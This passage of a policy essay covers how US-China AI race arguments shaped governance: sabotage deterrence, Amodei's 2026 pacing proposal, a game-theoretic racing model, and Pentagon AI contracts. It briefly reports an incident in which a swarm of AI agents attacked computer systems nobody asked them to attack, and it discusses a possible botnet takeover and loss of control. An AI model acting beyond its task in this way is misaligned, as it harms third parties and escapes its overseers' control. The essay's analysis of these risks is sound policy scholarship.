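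Under the order as signed, the Genesis Mission is a science programme, far from a state effort to build superintelligence. The Federal Register text mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and the models it describes are for particular sciences. Frontier AI companies keep their models and staff and continue to compete with one another. The platform must meet rules on classification and cybersecurity, and officials must vet outside users, but these rules protect federal research and do not cover the companies' own systems. A government could later put such a platform to other uses.

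### The threat of sabotage

The best-known objection to a real Manhattan Project came from people who also treat superintelligence as a national security matter. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. In March 2025 he wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They accept that superintelligence could bring decisive power, and argue that for this very reason rivals would not let one country reach for it:

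1. A country that gained a monopoly on superintelligence could disarm or dominate every other country.
2. A country that tried and lost control of its system could endanger everyone, including its rivals.
3. A rival therefore faces disaster whether the attempt succeeds or fails, and has reason to stop it early.
4. Rivals have the means. They can spy on a project, corrupt its training runs with covert cyberattacks, attack its power supply, and in the last resort bomb its data centres, which are large and hard to hide.
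5. An open bid for monopoly would therefore invite sabotage, and a government that understands this should not make one.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the position of the major powers. To keep it stable, they suggest that governments spell out how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities so an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals see enough to avoid a panicked strike. They also want to keep dangerous AI and advanced chips away from terrorists and keep the United States competitive, so they are not proposing to halt AI development.

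Aschenbrenner anticipated part of this. In *The Free World Must Prevail* he expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, because countries that are behind would want to disable the leading country's computers before the gap became permanent. He proposes guarding the data centres against sabotage and attack, and building so large a lead that China negotiates instead. But a rival that believes his premises has its best and perhaps last chance to attack while the defences and the lead are still being built.

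The deterrence argument has weak points too. Mutual assured destruction relies on a threat to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, but the AI version requires a country to strike a nuclear-armed opponent first, using uncertain intelligence to decide when. Leaders may doubt that anyone would take that risk. Sabotage may also achieve little, since copies of the model and its makers' knowledge can survive the destruction of a building. If the attack only delays the leading country by a few months, it might provoke a war without stopping the project.

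These doubts make sabotage a less reliable check than its proponents hope, but an open bid for superintelligence would still be risky. A rival might attack despite poor odds if it thinks the alternative is permanent defeat. Whether China would do so depends on what its leaders believe about superintelligence, and a congressional programme advertised as a race to acquire it could well convince them that losing would be permanent.

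### A trap made of its own premises

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman made this argument more general in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). Like advocates of a race, they assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments act rationally on this belief. They argue that these assumptions make the race dangerous in three ways. Rivals who expect to lose everything have a reason to start a war. Competitors under that pressure will cut the safety work that keeps a system under control. If one government wins, the officials who command the system will hold so much power that elections, courts and legislatures may no longer restrain them.

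Katzke and Futerman think that governments face what game theory calls a trust dilemma, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each side's best outcome is for both to hold back, because even racing successfully while the other holds back risks war and loss of control. Racing makes sense only for a government that expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off. If governments do face a trust dilemma, monitoring and agreements that give each side good evidence of what the other is doing would serve the national interest of both.

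Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how leaders rank the outcomes. A president who thinks both misalignment and a Chinese attack unlikely will prefer winning alone to mutual restraint, which makes it one. Aschenbrenner's objection about secret breakout applies too, since a government may prefer mutual restraint but not trust the other side to keep to it. But the objection also counts against his own plan. If a lead of mere months is decisive and the other side is bound to cheat, the pauses he wants during the intelligence explosion look almost as risky as mutual restraint.

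Rebecca Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (September 2026) argues from a nuclear policy perspective that nuclear analogies have distorted thinking about command and control, safety and the Manhattan Project itself. Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison useful in one respect, because the heads of frontier AI companies, like an American president ordering a nuclear launch, can make decisions alone that could harm millions. She argues that it fails because the harm happens differently. A launch kills directly within half an hour, while a released model does its damage later, through users who turn it to biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, and nothing in the nuclear world resembles releasing a capability to the general public. Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with these threats, and a race would take that time away.

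Her point about sole authority also bears on Aschenbrenner's demand for a "sane chain of command". He objects to letting a company's chief executive hold something like the nuclear button, but the chain of command for the actual button ends with one person, and Gibbons cites polls in which most Americans are uncomfortable with this. Aschenbrenner relies on the courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials, but these checks would have to work on a secret programme moving at the speed he predicts.

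### Could a state project be safer?

The case for a state project is worth considering on safety grounds alone. Thieves who take a model's weights can run it without the precautions its developer built in. Security good enough to keep spies out also helps contain a misaligned system. Companies that race each other have a commercial reason to skip tests. In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner argues that an American lead is useful for safety only if someone can decide to give up some of it by slowing down, and several competing companies would first have to agree. A single project could delay the next training run by three months on one person's order. He doubts that regulation could react quickly enough when the facts change every week.

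His point about competition is serious, because the companies' promises depend on what their rivals do. But a state project would end only the race between American companies, and would probably intensify the one between countries. The original Manhattan Project is a discouraging example, because the single authority that could have paused it carried on after Germany's surrender. A state can slow down more easily than five competing firms can, but it will have little reason to if the purpose of its programme is to win.

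Some of the security benefit does not require a merger. Aschenbrenner himself says in *Lock Down the Labs* that companies could immediately adopt the practices of secretive trading firms, and could probably resist ordinary industrial espionage without the state. The government could then help vet staff and guard data centres through contracts or regulation. The argument for a full project rests on the need to defend against a state that makes theft its highest priority. *America's Superintelligence Project*, which favours strong measures, warns that such a project would itself be hard to set up and secure.

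### Nationalisation without the race

By 2026 some people wanted the government to take over AI companies for reasons that had little to do with China. The journalist Spencer Ackerman, a critic of the American security services, published *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* on 2 November 2026. He calls frontier AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs and wants the state to use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies without paying their owners. He presents this as a question of sovereignty, of whether the public or a handful of executives will control a technology that threatens people's lives, jobs and freedom.

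Ackerman cites warnings from inside the industry but does not quite trust them. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above ten per cent, and Ackerman wonders whether the companies are building an extinction machine or committing ordinary fraud. In his view, either would justify a seizure. His argument therefore does not depend on Aschenbrenner's premises about speed or a decisive military lead, though he agrees that private executives should not control such power.

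His plan faces an obvious legal obstacle, since the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property. It also faces a political one, because the Defense Production Act gives its powers to the president, whose agencies would then own the models outright. Ackerman objects to AI companies embedding themselves in the security state, and public ownership would answer that objection only if Congress, or another body accountable to the public, controlled what those agencies did.

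### Three questions about the calls

Aschenbrenner and the Commission both declared that the United States was in danger from a Chinese lead in AI, and Aschenbrenner said the same of the whole free world. The exceptional measure they called for was a crash programme, which Congress had the power to approve but did not, so by late 2026 the attempt had failed on the stricter definition of securitization. It was more successful on the looser definition, because a president could compare AI research with a wartime weapons project in the preamble to a science programme, the Genesis Mission. Despite that preamble, the Genesis Mission did not need an emergency, because it ran through existing laboratories and ordinary budgets.

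Misalignment received less attention as the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI moved towards government. It was one of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for wanting a lead, but neither the Commission's recommendations nor the Genesis order mentions it. This is only modest evidence that concern about misalignment was displaced. A programme for fusion and materials research needs an alignment plan less than a superintelligence project would, and no one has shown that officials took money or staff from safety work to pay for it. Protection against theft and misuse survived in a narrower form, as rules for vetting the platform's users and guarding its data.

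The order gives authority to the energy secretary and the president's science adviser and invites companies and universities to be partners, but it reserves no place for safety advocates. Congress kept its control over money, which let it stop a Manhattan Project by not funding one. Aschenbrenner expected the companies to give up some of their independence, but by 2026 they had gained new access to the national laboratories and still decided for themselves what to build.

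## The race with China as an answer to calls to slow down

Congress did not fund a race to superintelligence, but the argument behind that proposal persisted: AI is a contest with China that the United States must win, so slowing down is itself the danger. In September 2026, the heads of several frontier AI companies said publicly that their industry was moving too fast, and President Trump responded with this argument.

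### A proposal to slow down, and the replies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), made the proposal on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how AI goes wrong, and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

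Amodei proposed three steps and did not ask anyone to stop training models. Each frontier AI company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

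Amodei did set the condition that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China, because he agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises his argument. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also backed limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

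Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised similar safety practices. Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'* lists Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as supporters too.

Trump replied the next day during a trip to Ireland, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation without naming any, and said that winning would help address the risks. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also claimed that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres (Zee News, *Trump vs. Silicon Valley*). In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift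 to China* (Leavy, 2026), a British commentator sided with Trump.

*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes Congress as divided and inactive on AI regulation. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted some guardrails but said that losing America's edge would be "a national security threat". Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, cited the chief executives' warnings and called for decisive action, but he gave no details either. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, said that the companies set the pace and could slow down on their own. Anthropic could indeed delay its own models without a law, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its competitors, which is why Amodei wants the companies to coordinate.

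On 14 September a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson responded to the proposal by warning against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter post by Alberto, quotes Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the plan an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Trump thought a slowdown would help China, while the newspaper thought the plan would hold China back. They were responding to different parts of the plan. A pause by American companies alone would help Chinese companies catch up, but Amodei combined his pause with chip restrictions meant to prevent that.

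### What Washington and Beijing announced

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, the White House published a fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). It announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both the next day. Beijing also listed the outcome in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

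The two accounts differ on what to call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use his term. Chinese statements kept to "artificial intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes a ministry spokesperson saying only that Beijing "respects the US side's wording". The leaders also emphasised different things. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Xi said at the White House that AI development must always stay under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

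Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead both the AI dialogue and the two countries' trade talks. Their teams had already held a first AI session during the trade talks of 20 to 23 September, according to China's Ministry of Commerce (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). The AI agreement came out of the same process as a $30 billion tariff arrangement (Reuters, *China, US agree to $30 billion tariff cut, AI dialogue*, 2026). Treating AI as one item in a trade negotiation makes it more like an ordinary bargaining issue than an emergency, and it means that a quarrel over tariffs could stop the AI talks.

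The channel lets one government warn the other when something goes wrong, but neither country agreed to limit what it builds. Amodei welcomed it anyway. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) called for cooperation with China on safety while keeping export controls. It also proposed a law requiring risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Amodei still thought stopping altogether was neither possible nor desirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. The two governments had scheduled the next round of the dialogue for the same month, when Trump and Xi were due to meet at a summit in Shenzhen. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that they also planned to meet in Miami in December.

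### The race argument in four premises

The reasoning behind "whoever wins AI wins" has four premises:

1. A lead in the most advanced AI gives a country a decisive advantage, and the United States has that lead.
2. If American companies slow down, the lead will pass to China.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the added risk of an accident that comes from going fast.
4. China would not make, or would not keep, an agreement under which both countries slow down.

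Despite their quarrel, Trump and Amodei both want to keep the American lead over China, and Amodei describes the consequences of losing it in more detail than Trump does. Amodei thinks the lead leaves some room for caution and that limited cooperation may be possible, whereas Trump treats the lead as a reason not to slow down at all.

### How large the lead is, and what it is worth

The Washington think tank Brookings puts China's best models several months or more behind the leading American ones. Chinese companies, especially start-ups, have less computing power and money. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic argued that democracies have a much larger lead in computing power than in model intelligence. The paper cites an estimate, reported by The Decoder, that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would supply only four per cent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia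 in 2026, and two per cent in 2027.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the gap between American and Chinese models' benchmark performance shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. That figure comes from early 2025, and a small gap on a test can hide a larger one on long, difficult tasks. Still, the narrowing is a reason to doubt that any lead will last.

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, asks what exactly a country would lead in. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other uses AI in more of its factories. Drones need minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines as well as software. He thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example by allowing a cyberattack that the victim can neither detect nor recover from. His objection means that someone who claims a decisive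 advantage has to say what it consists of. Such an advantage is still possible, since AI that improves itself quickly might produce one.

Whether China would overtake the United States also depends on how long the slowdown lasts. Trump says the United States leads "by a lot". If he is right, the country could slow down briefly and stay ahead, which weakens his case against a short slowdown. Alberto likewise says China is too far behind for pacing to threaten Western dominance.

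Chinese companies might also slow down if American ones did. Anthropic attributes their staying close partly to smuggled chips, access to American computing power through foreign data centres, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company that relies on distillation gains less when the stronger model improves more slowly. This effect has limits, because Chinese researchers make advances of their own, and a pause would give them time to catch up with what American companies had already released.

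Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, but under his own condition, a lead of several months allows only several months of extra work. He therefore wants to lengthen the lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor within American control. Export controls might provide the missing time, but they also give Beijing a reason to see the whole safety plan as an attempt to keep China behind.

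### *Racing to the Precipice*: a model with two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition can lead teams to neglect safety. Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

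A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e*, called enmity, measures the rivalry between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins as long as the win is safe, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.4. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the trailing team has two options:

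- It can let the leader win, for an expected payoff of (1 − *e*) × *s*.
- It can cut its own precautions just enough to overtake, for a payoff of almost *s* − 0.4.

The trailing team has no reason to overtake as long as the leader's safety level, *s*, is no higher than 0.4 ÷ *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. At full enmity the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. At half that enmity it can choose 0.8, which lowers the chance to 20 per cent. These are the safest stable outcomes, and the second also requires the trailing team to keep a safety level of 0.4. The trailing team gives up nothing by taking these precautions, because it expects to lose.

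Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead matches the result at full enmity. With less enmity, the leader can slow down by more than its lead to work on safety. The trailing team's enmity is what matters here, so how far the United States can slow down depends partly on how much Beijing would fear an American win. Washington could make more room for caution by extending its lead or by making an American win less frightening to China.

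Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also compared teams that know different things. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Full enmity (*e* = 1) | Half enmity (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 23% |

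Teams that know nothing about either side's capability choose full safety here, because cutting precautions would raise their chance of winning too little to justify the danger. A team that knows only its own capability, *c*, chooses a safety level of *c* ÷ (1 + *e*), up to 1, so a weak team takes more risks to make up for its weakness. When both teams know each other's capability, a team with a small lead has to cut its precautions too.

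More knowledge does not always increase the risk. If capabilities range only from 0 to 1, precautions have more effect on who wins, and at full enmity the risk is 50 per cent even for teams that know no one's capability, including their own. At half enmity, the risk is 42 per cent for teams that know each other's capabilities and 56 per cent for teams that know only their own.

These results assume that one team wins everything, each unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount, and only the winner's precautions matter. They also assume that teams choose their safety levels once and cannot make binding promises. Real companies can lose a race and still cause harm, as the July incident showed, and some safety work makes a product more useful. The assumption about promises matters most for policy, because embedded evaluators who could confirm how careful a company is would let it promise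 caution credibly. Telling rivals only how capable the company is could make things worse.

The model does not determine how bad a Chinese lead would be. Amodei expects Chinese projects to take alignment risks that American companies carefully prevent and, if they avoid an accident, to dominate democracies militarily. But he also describes American AI agents attacking systems unrelated to their task and admits that similar, less severe incidents happened at Anthropic. The American safety record may well be better than the Chinese one, but it is not good enough to make an American win safe. Bauschard adds that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but assumes, when discussing China, that AI will remain an obedient tool of states.

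The model also leaves out war, which Katzke and Futerman expect a race to make more likely. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

### How Beijing treats AI

China has also presented AI as a security matter, partly for domestic reasons. Jinghan Zeng's *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) found that the central government used security language to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old fears of technological backwardness and concern for the regime's survival made that language effective, and rivalry with the United States reinforced it. In Zeng's account, the leadership is trying to persuade its own officials and companies, much as American politicians use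 China to persuade Congress.

Official statements since 2025 combine ambition with caution. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that China must become self-reliant in AI, and spoke of unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. Later that year the government expanded its "AI Plus" programme, which Brookings describes as a push to use AI in manufacturing, health care, research, education and government. Brookings also says that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for offence and defence.

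Beijing regulates AI too. Since 2023, companies whose chatbots can shape public opinion have had to pass a security assessment before releasing them to the public, and the rules also cover political content. A safety framework that Chinese standards bodies issued in September 2025 lists loss of human control among the dangers. These measures are evidence that Beijing is willing to restrain its companies, but weaker evidence that it can prevent misalignment, because censorship rules do little to stop an agent from pursuing the wrong goal. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gave the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu failing grades on safety, although no American company did better than a C+.

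Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence. Chinese leaders' public emphasis on adopting AI across the economy supports him. He also warns that belief in such a race could start one, because American officials who hold it would act in ways that push Beijing to respond.

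People who disagree can point to Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder has described AGI as the goal, and in September 2025 the head of Alibaba set out a path to superintelligence. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. A secret state programme would also leave little public evidence, and the Party could quickly turn an ambitious company's work into a state project if it chose to. The evidence supports the claim that there is a contest over AI in general, in which some Chinese companies want superintelligence but the Party has not publicly made it a national goal. This is a weaker claim than the one behind the American race argument.

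*Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, an essay by the commentator Hanania, asks why a government so willing to suppress possible harms has not slowed AI. Beijing may not believe the most extreme forecasts, or it may believe them and want the technology anyway. If it doesn't believe them, it has little reason to race towards superintelligence or to accept costly limits. If it believes them and still wants the technology, a joint limit would interest it only if it could check that American companies were complying too.

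### Whether an agreement is possible

Since September, the dialogue has made it hard for defenders of the race argument to claim that Beijing will not even discuss AI risk on useful terms, although discussing risk is much easier than making concessions. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, hoped that Chinese developers would reach the same conclusions and that the two countries would slow down together. Katzke and Futerman, who see the race as a trust dilemma, would expect a joint slowdown if each government could see that the other was holding back.

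Verification is the hardest part. Evaluators with the same access as employees could notice a secret training run or a skipped test, but China is unlikely to give that access to an American organisation, and American companies are unlikely to give it to a Chinese one. Governments could start with steps that require less trust, such as agreeing on what counts as an incident, and then try mutual checks on large data centres. Washington could also offer to relax export controls in return for verified limits, but that would shrink the lead that Amodei thinks leaves room for caution.

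Neither government has tested the claim that an agreement is impossible. Trump rejected a slowdown before Xi arrived, and the September announcements mention no limit that one side proposed and the other refused. For now, the strongest reason for pessimism about an agreement is that it is generally difficult to check what a rival does with software.

### Security language in the companies' own lobbying

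The companies that asked for a slower pace in 2026 had helped to spread the race argument. In February 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its AI Action Plan, and OpenAI and Google sent theirs in March. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, quotes both submissions. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google said policy decisions would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition".

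Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the argument that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters said the United States would lose to China without the ban, but Congress did not enact it.

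Abiri accepts that AI raises real security problems but thinks deregulation fails to solve them, for three reasons. Technical leads disappear too quickly to be worth a permanent loss of safety. Clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. Weak oversight makes it easier for others to spread disinformation or obtain help with biological weapons, and in the long run to deploy AGI that nobody controls.

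Abiri's point about short leads weakens the argument for giving up rules to gain a few months. But a short lead is also easy to lose, which makes the fear of falling behind more reasonable. His claim that regulation can help innovation relies heavily on research about environmental rules, and evidence from car makers and factories may not apply to software that changes every few months. His argument about weapons and loss of control is stronger, because a rival's failure to regulate does not protect anyone from a dangerous model released at home.

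Anthropic used the same language for a different purpose, to argue for more regulation of trade. Its testimony and its May 2026 paper asked the government to restrict chip sales to China. But both companies had told Washington that the contest with China was decisive, and by September 2026 Trump was using that argument against their request to slow down. Some executives may have changed their minds as the technology became more dangerous. Still, companies choose which threats to describe to governments partly based on what they want in return, and they cannot control how a president later uses those descriptions.

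### What the race framing did in September 2026

Trump and Johnson said the American lead was under threat, and Johnson explicitly called its loss a threat to national security. No new emergency measure followed. The framing mainly helped the administration refuse Amodei's proposal, which was itself the exceptional step. Export controls, the clearest measure to come out of the race with China, predate this exchange. Under securitization theory, security language should move a government beyond normal politics, but here the president used it to defend existing policy. Amodei said that both humanity and the American lead were in danger, and protecting the lead limited how much he could ask for to protect humanity.

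Trump's reply is good evidence of displacement, because he cited the contest with China when he rejected a slowdown meant to prevent loss of control. But the contest may not have been the only cause of his refusal. He also dismissed the warnings as being about things that would not happen, and his administration had been hostile to AI safeguards since early 2025. The incident channel is a narrow case of absorption, because it addresses accidents after they happen, whereas Amodei wanted time to prevent them.

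The chief executives could reach the president and the press, and American technology leaders attended Xi's state banquet, but they did not get the policy several of them had asked for. Bessent and He gained control of the new dialogue, and its public terms include no seat for independent safety researchers. By November evaluators had access to Anthropic because the company had allowed it, and the voluntary White House Accord of 29 September encouraged other companies to do the same. Kumari (2026) points out in *AI slow down* that if the United States and China settle the pace of AI between them, other countries may also have little say over a technology whose failures could reach them.

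## The Pentagon's contracts with frontier AI companies

The argument that the United States is in an AI race with China gave the White House a reason to refuse new rules and the Pentagon a reason to buy faster. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that executives at military technology companies, such as Palantir's Shyam Sankar, cited the threat from China to argue for faster, less regulated Pentagon purchasing. Between January 2024 and May 2026, AI companies that had once restricted military work became suppliers to the armed forces. Most of the change came through company policies and contract clauses, and it required no emergency declaration.

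### Companies drop their restrictions

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then deleted those words but kept a rule against using its products to harm people or develop weapons. It said the new wording allowed national security projects such as cybersecurity tools.

In November 2024 Meta made an exception to its ban on military use of its Llama models, allowing US defense agencies and their contractors to use them for military purposes. Anyone can download the models' weights, and a few days earlier Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an older Llama model despite the ban.

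Google followed in February 2025 by dropping its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It had made the pledge after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. When the company dropped the pledge, Demis Hassabis and another Google executive cited global competition for leadership in AI and said that democracies should lead.

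Fortune (2025) reported in July 2025 that Silicon Valley's taboo on working with the Pentagon had fallen away. OpenAI and Meta had changed their rules under President Biden, and Google did so almost a year before the Pentagon began demanding looser terms from its suppliers. Only Google gave the AI race as its main reason. All three companies also stood to gain customers. Companies can rewrite their usage policies at any time.

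### The agreements of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to develop AI agents for the armed forces. The military technology news site DefenseScoop had reported OpenAI's award a month earlier. According to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025), the Pentagon did not specify the missions.

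The widely quoted $200 million was a maximum. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists the OpenAI agreement with a potential value of $1,999,999, about a hundredth of that, though the listed figure may cover only part of the work. The Pentagon used an other transaction agreement, a type of contract that exempts prototype projects from many normal purchasing rules.

In September 2026, The Intercept obtained over 400 pages of contract records through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes agreements that went well beyond selling software. The companies promised prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to combat. All four agreements also provided for the company and the Pentagon to share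 information with each other. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told Biddle that the terms had engineers working "in lockstep" with the military on surveillance, targeting and killing. Heavy redactions make it hard to tell how much of that work took place.

The companies offered different things. TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* lists Anthropic's Claude Gov models for classified work, Google's cloud systems (some cut off from the internet for secrecy), and xAI's Grok 4 with engineers to adapt it. Grok had posted racist and antisemitic comments a week before the announcement. The Pentagon told NBC News that such risks "did not warrant excluding" the technology and that it would manage them during the prototype stage.

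That answer is reasonable if the prototype stage includes demanding tests, but the Pentagon said little about them. Jack Shanahan, who ran an earlier Pentagon AI office, told DefenseScoop that officials should have said publicly that they would work with the four companies to understand how they test their models. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, argues more broadly that the Pentagon has revealed too little about its AI systems for the public or legislators to scrutinise them.

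### "Any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum giving officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. The term lets the Pentagon use a model for any legal purpose, even if the company's own policy forbids it. A commentary on longform.social quotes his instruction to buy models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In the memorandum, Hegseth also described military AI as a race and told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

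The clause was new to the companies. The blogger thezvi writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic's original agreement did not include it, that such explicit language is unusual in defense contracts, and that the Pentagon asked for it later.

Officials told Axios that the armed forces could not argue with an AI supplier over individual uses before or after an operation (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026). A missile manufacturer does not approve targets, and voters cannot remove a chief executive who makes a bad decision about war. On this view, Congress and the courts should set the limits, and a company that dislikes them can decline the contract.

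The argument is weaker where the law predates the technology. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals* summarises Amodei's objection that current law leaves a gap for mass surveillance through commercial data sets. Government agencies can buy location records and browsing histories from data brokers, and AI could make it easy to combine them into profiles of millions of people. Lawmakers wrote most surveillance law before this was possible, so "any lawful use" permits any practice that Congress has not yet considered banning.

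A March 2026 letter published by Senator Warner's office called Hegseth's strategy "conspicuously silent" on governance. It accepted rapid adoption of commercial AI as a legitimate goal but objected that the strategy disregarded legal oversight and proper testing.

The Pentagon adopted commercial chatbots quickly, offering them to millions of service members, civilian staff and contractors through its GenAI.mil platform. By February 2026 ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were all available on unclassified military systems, and by May the Pentagon said that 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil. That number includes everyone who has tried the platform, so it is weak evidence of how many rely on it. The rollout may still matter, because Bourbeau's work on French detention centres suggests that officials keep using a tool once their daily work depends on it, even if political enthusiasm fades.

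### A request for fewer refusals

A refusal is a model's response when it declines a request, such as one for help making a bomb. Developers train models to refuse using examples of requests they should decline. Many also run separate filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous questions or answers. The refusal rate is the share of requests the system declines.

The Intercept's records include an updated OpenAI contract, labelled P00003, in which the Pentagon asked for a version of the company's technology with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) also describes a separate document that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February, agreeing to an expanded P00003.

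Militaries have good reasons to want models that refuse fewer requests. A model trained for the public may decline harmless questions because they resemble dangerous ones. A bomb disposal officer has to ask how explosives work, a medical unit has to know what a nerve agent does to the body, and analysts studying an enemy's missile programme need a model that will discuss missiles.

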